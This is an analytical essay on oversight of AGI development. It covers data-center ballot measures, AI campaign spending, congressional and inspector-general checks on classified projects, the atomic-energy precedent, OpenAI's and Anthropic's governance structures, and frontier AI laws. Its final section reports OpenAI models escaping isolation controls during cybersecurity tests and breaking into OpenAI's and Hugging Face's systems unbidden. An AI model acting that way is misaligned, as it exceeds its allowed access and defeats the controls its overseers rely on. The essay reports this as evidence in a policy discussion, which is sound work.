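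A modern AGI project would be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. In 1944 the United States was fighting a world war, and newspapers cooperated with voluntary censorship. Today the leading researchers are well known, and a project would need huge numbers of chips and its own power supply. Voters would almost certainly know it existed, but they might know only about as much as the people living near Oak Ridge, who could see the site but not what happened inside.

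### Data centers on the ballot

Americans cannot vote on a private lab's decisions either, but in November 2026 some of them voted on data centers, the warehouses of computers that labs need to train and run their models. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Supporters of limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them.

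*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a broader count of 47 measures, and the side favoring restriction won 46 of them. About 260,000 people voted, 73% of them for restriction. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot and overturned it by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Few national programs face this kind of accountability, in which voters can judge one decision by itself and reverse it.

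The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing before the town could approve large industrial projects. Lundry points out that the ballot text did not mention data centers. Voters who wanted to stop a building in their town may have cared less about a general procedure for questioning developers.

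These votes gave residents power over land but not over AI models. A company that can't build in Wilmington may build in another state, and the residents learn nothing about what it trains there. Most voters were probably not trying to regulate AGI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and Lundry thinks voters worried about their bills rather than the technology.

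The elections for Congress on the same day were an example of bundling. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities of voters opposed having a data center built in their community. Most Republicans did too, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue helped Democrats somewhat, since most opponents of data centers backed them. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Democrats did well generally that year, so it is hard to know how many votes the attack won him.

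### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Polls give very different answers about AI's importance, mainly because they asked different questions:

- Over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote, although CBS News found that other issues mattered more.
- In the Associated Press and NORC survey, 35% named AI among the most important issues, compared with 85% for the economy.
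- In Navigator Research's survey, where people could choose only one priority for Congress, 1% chose AI.

A person can call ten issues important but has only one vote for each office. The question that forces a choice is therefore better evidence of whether AI would decide that vote, although Navigator asked it six months before the election. Politicians' expectations matter too, because politicians avoid what they think voters will punish. In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, though that share may be higher now.

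In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 86% of adults supported independent AI safety standards even if these slowed development. But it was not clear which party a supporter of such standards should vote for. In an October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), 26% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. Voters can remove an official they blame, but they also need a reason to think the replacement would do better.

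If both parties supported a race with China, voters who wanted a government AGI project to slow down could replace the president and still get the same policy.

### Campaign money

Voters also have to compete with the AI companies for politicians' attention. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), super PACs spent $79 million on AI's behalf or in response to it across 68 congressional seats. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the fighting was between two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

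Their biggest fight was a June primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did little to advance light regulation. In South Carolina's Senate race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

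Election results may be the wrong measure of whether Leading the Future's spending works. Stan reports that the super PAC spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Spending there can do little to change who wins, but it may earn the goodwill of people who will vote on AI laws. Voters also had trouble seeing who was paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

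A federal agency could not fund a super PAC, so nationalization would remove one of the labs' ways of influencing their overseers, but not all of them. Although federal law bars companies with government contracts from contributing to federal campaigns, their executives can still give their own money, as Brockman did.

### Decisions between elections

The next regular federal election is on November 7, 2028. In the two years before it, a government project could train a new model, find dangerous capabilities, decide they were manageable and deploy the model in the armed forces. Voters who had found out could punish the president's party afterwards, but they could not undo the theft of the model's weights or a war that the model helped to start.

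Private labs could make equally serious decisions in the same period, and voters can influence them only indirectly, by electing people who are willing to regulate them. Voters can influence a government project more directly, but still only through the same elections, in which they also weigh many other issues. This more direct influence would help most with large, public questions, such as whether to have the project and how much to spend on it. It would help much less with a decision to skip a test or widen a model's permissions, which few voters would ever hear about.

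Congress could make elections matter more by having the project's legal authorization expire a few months after each one. Newly elected members would then have to renew it openly, and candidates would have to take a position beforehand. Between renewals, voters would still have to rely on people with clearances who could see the project's decisions and object before it was too late.

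## Can Congress and inspectors general oversee a classified project?

Between elections, a few members of Congress, their aides and an inspector general would do most of the oversight. Members can see classified information without a background investigation because they hold office. Their aides need security clearances, and the aides who know most about AI might not have them. A member could then learn about a dangerous model and have almost nobody to discuss it with.

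### How Congress pays for secret programs

Congress normally passes an authorization act to permit a program and set its conditions, and a separate appropriations act to fund it. For secret programs, the details go into a *classified annex*, a document that committees write to accompany the public bill. Few of the members who vote on the bill read the annex.

A Pentagon AGI project would probably be a *special access program*, which keeps its own list of approved people. The law specifies who in Congress must be told about such programs and other secret activities.

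| Activity | Who must hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Special access program at the Pentagon | The armed services and appropriations committees | At least 30 days before it starts, then yearly |
| Special access program whose details the defense secretary withholds from the yearly report | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | Yearly |
| Intelligence activity | The two intelligence committees | Continuously |
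| Covert action, in extraordinary circumstances | Eight people: both parties' leaders in each chamber and on each intelligence committee | Normally before it starts |

Training a model is not a covert action, so the eight-person rule would matter mainly if the government used the model in secret operations abroad. But the defense secretary could share the details of a Pentagon project with only a handful of legislators. Those legislators could object in private but could not tell their colleagues why they should vote against funding the project.

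Congress's most powerful way to punish a project that misleads it is to cut off funding, but legislators who want to beat China to AGI are unlikely to cancel the program meant to do it. Threats of smaller penalties are more credible. In December 2025, Congress withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Presidents can soften such penalties by moving money from elsewhere in the budget. During the government shutdown in October 2025, the administration paid troops with about $8 billion that Congress had provided for research.

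Committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. If an official refuses, the committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department won't prosecute officials who refuse on the president's instructions. The committee can sue instead, but that can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after the president he served had left office.

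The Senate can refuse to confirm the project's leaders, although this gives it leverage only when a post is open. As a last resort, a member of Congress could reveal a secret in a floor speech. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their chamber could discipline them, and agencies would probably share less with Congress afterwards.

### What an inspector general can do

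Inspectors general work inside an agency all year, so they can notice things that a committee holding occasional hearings would miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. The Inspector General Act of 1978, which governs most of them, lets them read their agency's records, subpoena documents, hire their own staff and take complaints from employees. It also requires them to keep both the agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems.

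Most inspectors general have no power to order changes, and they can examine only one agency, which would be a problem for a project spread across several. Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general to follow one subject across the government, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, no special inspector general is operating now.

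Some agency heads can also stop an inspector general's inquiry. The defense secretary can block an audit, investigation or subpoena that involves intelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets, if the secretary decides this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to give them reasons. The heads of the CIA, the Justice Department and several other agencies have similar powers. Congress would therefore learn that an agency head had stopped an inquiry, but perhaps not what the inquiry would have found.

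The energy secretary has no such power, even though the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress could therefore make an AGI project harder to shield from its inspector general by putting it in that department instead of the Pentagon.

Even an inquiry that nobody blocks may have little effect. In December 2025, the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned military strike from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the inquiry. Hegseth declined to be interviewed, said the report exonerated him and kept his job. In Bovens's terms, the process informed Congress and the public but failed at questioning and consequences.

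### The atomic precedent

The closest American precedent for a nationalized AGI industry is atomic energy after the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control of the bomb program and a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The government owned the material for bombs and reactors, and private companies could not own a reactor until the law changed in 1954. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

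Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", words Congress later used for inspectors general. The Joint Committee could write legislation, which joint committees normally can't do. It had one subject, its own expert staff and access to secrets, so on paper it was close to an ideal overseer.

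In practice, the Joint Committee's knowledge had gaps. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the 1946 act and led the committee, complained in a speech that Congress did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. But the committee sometimes made the commission explain itself. In 1957 it held public hearings on radioactive fallout from bomb tests, where outside scientists could question official assurances. The Senate also punished a former commission chairman, Lewis Strauss, who had clashed with a leading member of the Joint Committee over withholding information. In 1959 it rejected his nomination as commerce secretary by 49 votes to 46.

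The committee was much less willing to slow the program down. In late 1949, three of the five commissioners opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon lobbied President Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after two members of the committee, encouraged companies to build reactors by limiting what the industry would have to pay after an accident. It capped total compensation for one accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million.

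Secrecy helped turn the committee from an overseer of the atomic program into a promoter of it. Other members of Congress could not check the committee's judgments, so they usually deferred to it. Some of its leading members also came from states where large atomic facilities provided many jobs, including New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington. An AI committee could easily attract members from states with big data centers or laboratories.

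By the 1970s, critics were objecting that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, gave the two jobs to separate agencies, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. Congress can repair a nationalized program, but this repair came almost three decades after it created the commission.

Some of the program's worst secrets lasted longer. Between 1945 and 1947, government-backed doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body excretes it, mostly without telling them what it was. The last injection came six months after the civilian commission took over. In April 1947, a commission official told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might turn public opinion against it or lead to lawsuits. A House subcommittee published a report on the experiments in 1986, and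 the Energy Department began opening its records in 1993. A presidential advisory committee then identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, although most used small doses that probably did little harm.

The Joint Committee's right to information neither prevented nor exposed any of this. Officials had a legitimate reason to hide bomb designs, and the same system let them hide misconduct. An AGI project's staff could similarly classify the record of an embarrassing accident along with technical details that foreign spies would want.

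### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government. CBS News counted 17. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, counted 18 affected agencies and found that, among cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept theirs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House sent a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and agency heads then cut the inspectors general off from their devices, networks and offices.

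A president may dismiss an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022, after removals in Trump's first term, Congress also required detailed reasons for each dismissal. Trump gave neither notice nor reasons when he dismissed inspectors general in his second term. Eight of them sued, including the Pentagon's.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law ("That much is obvious") by firing inspectors general without proper notice to Congress, but she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive (2025) quotes Reyes calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". The president could have reinstated the officials, sent Congress a proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. The notice was supposed to give Congress time to object, but the court had no effective way to restore that time once it had passed.

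Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on a related case. In July 2026, after that ruling, Reyes told both sides to prepare their final arguments.

Some lawyers think the notice rule intruded on the president's power. America First Legal, a conservative group, filed a brief supporting Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department inspector general who sided with the president. The group argued that presidents can normally dismiss the people they appoint, and that protecting inspectors general would make executive officials less accountable.

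### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court accepted a broad version of that argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump dismissed her because keeping a Democratic appointee didn't fit the administration's priorities, although by statute a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court sided with Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

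Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion is partly about accountability. He argues that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that the public knows whom to blame, and that if the president can't dismiss officials who use that power, they answer to nobody the voters elected. Supporters of a government AGI project make much the same case for a chain of command that ends with the president.

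But voters can't blame a president for what they never hear about, and an inspector general's job is to tell Congress things the president's appointees might prefer to hide. A president who can fire the inspector general at will has some control over what Congress hears, so the argument is weakest for a classified program.

The ruling did not settle whether Congress can protect inspectors general from removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior below the president. In a separate decision the same day, it upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

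Congress probably can't recreate the Atomic Energy Commission in its original form, because the commissioners had the same protection from dismissal that the Court struck down. The safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a centralized project would have the same problem if it held executive power.

### The watchdogs in 2026

Inspectors general are doing less than they did before the removals. Those at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service cited in NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. Their staffs had shrunk by nearly 20% on average. Government shutdowns also affected when they released their reports, according to an editor's note in the Partnership's *Oversight diminished* (2026),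 so the drop may not all be due to weaker oversight.

At the end of 2025, 55% of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* from CREW, an ethics watchdog group.

Some of the new inspectors general work closely with the departments they oversee. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary before becoming the department's inspector general. She told NOTUS that her office no longer issues early public alerts about urgent problems, which the secretary's staff had found distracting. It also briefs Congress only when it releases a report, and only if members ask. Mason says the office is still independent, and the White House calls Trump's nominees highly qualified. But a committee overseeing an AGI project would need warnings before decisions are made, and a briefing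 on a finished report could come too late.

Agencies have also withheld information. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing only "management preference". An employee of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told NOTUS that the office had not started some inquiries because they "were not going to go anywhere". These agencies were withholding mostly unclassified information, but a secret project could give national security as a more acceptable reason to refuse.

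The institutions that support inspectors general are weaker too. In October 2025, the administration cut off funding for the council that coordinates their work. The cutoff took down a website holding tens of thousands of their reports, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025). Some of the funding later resumed. A House bill would abolish the council and move part of its work to the White House budget office. The Project On Government Oversight opposes the bill in *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026). Former leaders of the council have proposed their own reforms, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026).

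The Pentagon is the most important department for a military AGI project. Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that the president proposed cutting the Pentagon inspector general's budget by only 6%, compared with 28% at the Justice Department. But the Pentagon's new inspector general is a Trump appointee. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that lawmakers from both parties worried that the administration's actions would discourage whistleblowers and weaken inspectors general.

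### Checks that a president cannot ignore

The record since January 2025 supports the objection that these checks work only as long as a president tolerates them. Trump fired inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice, and the firings stood. Supporters of a government project can reply that Congress wrote weak rules and could write stronger ones, because *Slaughter* limits only some of its options.

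The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a board can act. Suppose the law forbade the project to train a larger model unless four members of a five-member board agreed, with no more than three members from one party. If the president dismissed the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not approve a larger model, and the Senate would have to confirm any replacements. If the law instead allowed training to continue until the board voted to halt it, the project could keep going while seats were empty.

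Congress could also release money in stages, each only after GAO auditors had examined the project. Only Congress, not the president, can remove the GAO's head. Agencies could still refuse to let the auditors in, as some do now, but then they would not get the next payment. These rules would work better than a notice requirement because officials could not gain by ignoring them.

Such rules would be hard to pass. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that a president would probably veto a law reducing the office's power, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to override it. Congress can avoid a fight over a separate bill by adding conditions to one the president needs. It passed the 2022 rules on inspectors general this way, as part of the annual defense act. Congress would have the most leverage before it first funded an AGI project, when the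 president still needed its approval. A president might also claim that binding conditions interfere with command of the armed forces, and courts have not decided how that argument would apply to training an AI model.

Even strict control of funding would give Congress more power over some decisions than others. A larger model requires more chips and electricity, so the project would have to return to Congress for money to build one. But once a model exists, officials could give it a new military task or wider permissions at little extra cost, and might tell only a few legislators.

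## What holds private labs to account

The chief executive of a private lab answers to a board of directors, investors, customers, courts and regulators. Most of them can question only part of what the lab does, and some can't punish it at all. The lab also doesn't need Congress to fund its next model, and no inspector general reviews its files.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

The strongest penalty a company can impose on its chief executive is dismissal. In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had to put its mission of making AGI benefit humanity ahead of any duty to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire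 them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but too little information and support. One of them, Helen Toner, later recalled that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board gave employees and investors almost no evidence for its decision, so the people it depended on had little reason to support it. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

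A board can therefore lose to the people it supervises if they can take the company's value elsewhere.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general enforce the purposes of charities, so OpenAI needed Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change. Both states' attorneys general attached conditions:

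- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

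These conditions gave two elected officials a continuing role in overseeing a frontier lab. However, they require only two of the foundation's directors to be from outside the company's board, so the foundation and the company can share most of their directors. When the foundation's safety committee reviews a release, the foundation's other directors may have approved it as directors of the company. The attorneys general also had the most leverage while OpenAI was waiting for their answer. To enforce the conditions now, they might have to sue one of the richest companies in the world.

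### Who can enforce a public purpose

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for years, but no charity controls it. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

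The people affected cannot enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Since the company listed in November, the threshold has been $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, so a small pension fund could now bring a case.

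Winning a lawsuit would still be difficult. The directors satisfy the law if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that released a risky model to keep up with competitors could probably meet that standard. Delaware also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but the directors can choose how to measure success.

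### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic added a second safeguard, a trust whose single special share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust is designed to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders.

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't forbid a release, but they can replace directors who allow one. That power depends on the trust filling its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. The trust's directors therefore held only three of the six occupied seats, and Anthropic's chief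 executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust also answers to almost nobody. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and loops found that neither the trust agreement nor any regular report from the trust was public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed critical reading of the registration statement, concludes, however, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be better at judging whether executives are honest than whether a model is safe.

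### Shareholders without control

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. That price valued the company at well over $1 trillion, although estimates vary depending on which shares are counted.

Anthropic's new shareholders can vote, but on most matters they cannot outvote a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, one of which consists of a single share, held by that company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

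| Holder | Votes on most shareholder matters | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven |
| Seven founders, through their joint company | 50.1% | The other three |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | At most 49.9% | None, if the founders agree |
| Amazon, Google and other holders of nonvoting shares | None, except where the law requires a vote | None |

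Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the 50.1% of votes, so four people can outvote every other shareholder. If the founders can't form a majority, those votes follow the ordinary shareholders' votes. The arrangement ends once fewer than three of the founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

Anthropic presents this as a way to protect its mission from investors who want faster profits. That is a reasonable aim if investors are the main threat to safety, but the arrangement protects the founders just as well from investors who think the founders are being reckless. Shareholders who disapprove can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock.

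### What a listing reveals

Vonk (2026) observes in *Anthropic goes public* that, before the listing, Anthropic accounted for itself in blog posts and research reports on a schedule it chose. It must now publish financial results every quarter, have an outside firm audit its yearly accounts, and promptly announce certain events, such as a director's departure or a cyberattack that matters to investors. If the registration statement contained a material falsehood, including one about safety, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

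The company disclosed a good deal to investors. The first risk it lists is that its models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again. But Mowshowitz thinks the company downplayed the danger, treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and mentioning existential risk only briefly. A company selling shares has reason to warn investors, since a warning is a defense if they sue, but it also has reason to sound like a normal business.

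Securities law exists to protect investors, which limits what the public can learn about AI from the disclosures it requires. Anthropic disclosed that it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but no securities rule specifically requires it to disclose a failed safety test, a training run or the abilities of a model it uses only internally. The usual standard is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, and a model could become much better at helping someone make a biological weapon without changing the company's expected profits. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that omitting even an important fact violates the main antifraud rule only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading.

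### When customers leave

Customers can punish a lab without going through a committee or a judge. In late February 2026, after OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon, many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app store. Within days, OpenAI had amended the contract to rule out domestic surveillance more explicitly, and Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement. In this case, customers knew what had happened and had a similar product to switch to.

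Customers more often leave over quality or price. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He attributes the slowdown partly to users who disliked several of its models and were impressed by a new one from OpenAI. Individual users have little leverage because a large share of Anthropic's revenue comes from a limited number of customers and sales channels.

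Victims who were never a lab's customers, such as the Philadelphia police, can't hold it to account by leaving. They also can't count on its customers to leave on their behalf. If someone uses a lab's model to attack a hospital's computers, the attacker may be a customer with no reason to leave, and the other customers may never hear about the attack or learn which model the attacker used.

### Paying for harm

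A hospital in that position could sue. Families have already sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls soon after the first of these cases, in 2025. Lawsuits can also force a lab to hand over internal documents, and settlements can be large. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of books.

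The authors in that case could show which books the company had copied. Someone injured through an AI model would usually have to prove that the lab was careless or the model defective, and that this caused the injury even though someone else chose to misuse the model. Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows. A lab worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent the last $9 trillion.

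### Frontier AI laws

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, so the main statutes come from California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act), and the European Union.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
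| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets AI companies design their own precautions but makes them publish evidence, which government bodies can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on the law's first year, gives two reasons for this approach. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be wrong, and the labs have much of the expertise. The public sees less of the evidence than the state does. According to a summary by the California Legislature, incident reports, assessments of the risks from internal models and certain employee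 reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming companies. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

The bill's supporters had wanted stronger checks than it finally included. An early version required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to answer opponents' objections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger.

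A published framework lets outsiders compare a lab's conduct with its commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the relevant wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and the state does not appear to have fined any lab. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in the equivalent of the maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes.

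European penalties are larger. A fine of three percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in over the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The European Commission can also demand information, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission gained the power to fine developers such as Anthropic only in August 2026 and seems not to have used it yet. The EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an American government project would probably be exempt.

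The state laws may not last either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override them with a weaker national law.

### Proposals for stronger powers

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would address several weaknesses of SB 53 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum standards instead of letting companies write their own, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model immediately. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

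In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The new recommendations would make independent testing compulsory, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

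Rob Reich of Stanford University, one of the experts behind the recommendations, told reporters that a lab's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). The comparison leaves out the federal government's June export controls and October directive on incidents. But it is fair about routine inspections, which restaurants must accept even when no one has fallen ill.

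No such federal proposal, including the revised FRONTIER Act, has become law. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined what he wants from Congress. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would adopt only some of these measures alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the company would accept the embedded evaluators but wants the rest to apply to the whole industry.

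He also reads the registration statement as describing a business that would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. This makes Amodei's call for a law more believable, because a company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. It also shows why the labs' own restraint is a poor substitute for that rule. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders reserved the right to move more slowly for safety, even if that made the company less competitive, but nobody outside the company can make them use that right.

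### When the lab picks the subject

Much of what the public knows about dangerous behavior by AI models comes from the labs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models escaped their isolation controls while taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not told them to target Hugging Face.

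In Bovens's terms, a disclosure like this belongs to the informing stage, but it is a weak form of informing because the lab decides what it can be questioned about. If one lab finds ten serious problems and publishes three, while another finds three and publishes all of them, outsiders see three reports from each. If a third lab published nothing, it might look the safest, and outsiders might punish the lab that published everything it found.

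The labs reply that they have disclosed events that embarrassed them and have asked governments to make disclosure compulsory. OpenAI wants consistent rules on transparency and accountability, public institutions that evaluate models before release, and support for independent assessments. It argues that governments should agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them later. Labs can also point to cases where they let outsiders look for faults. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company extended the monitoring in response.

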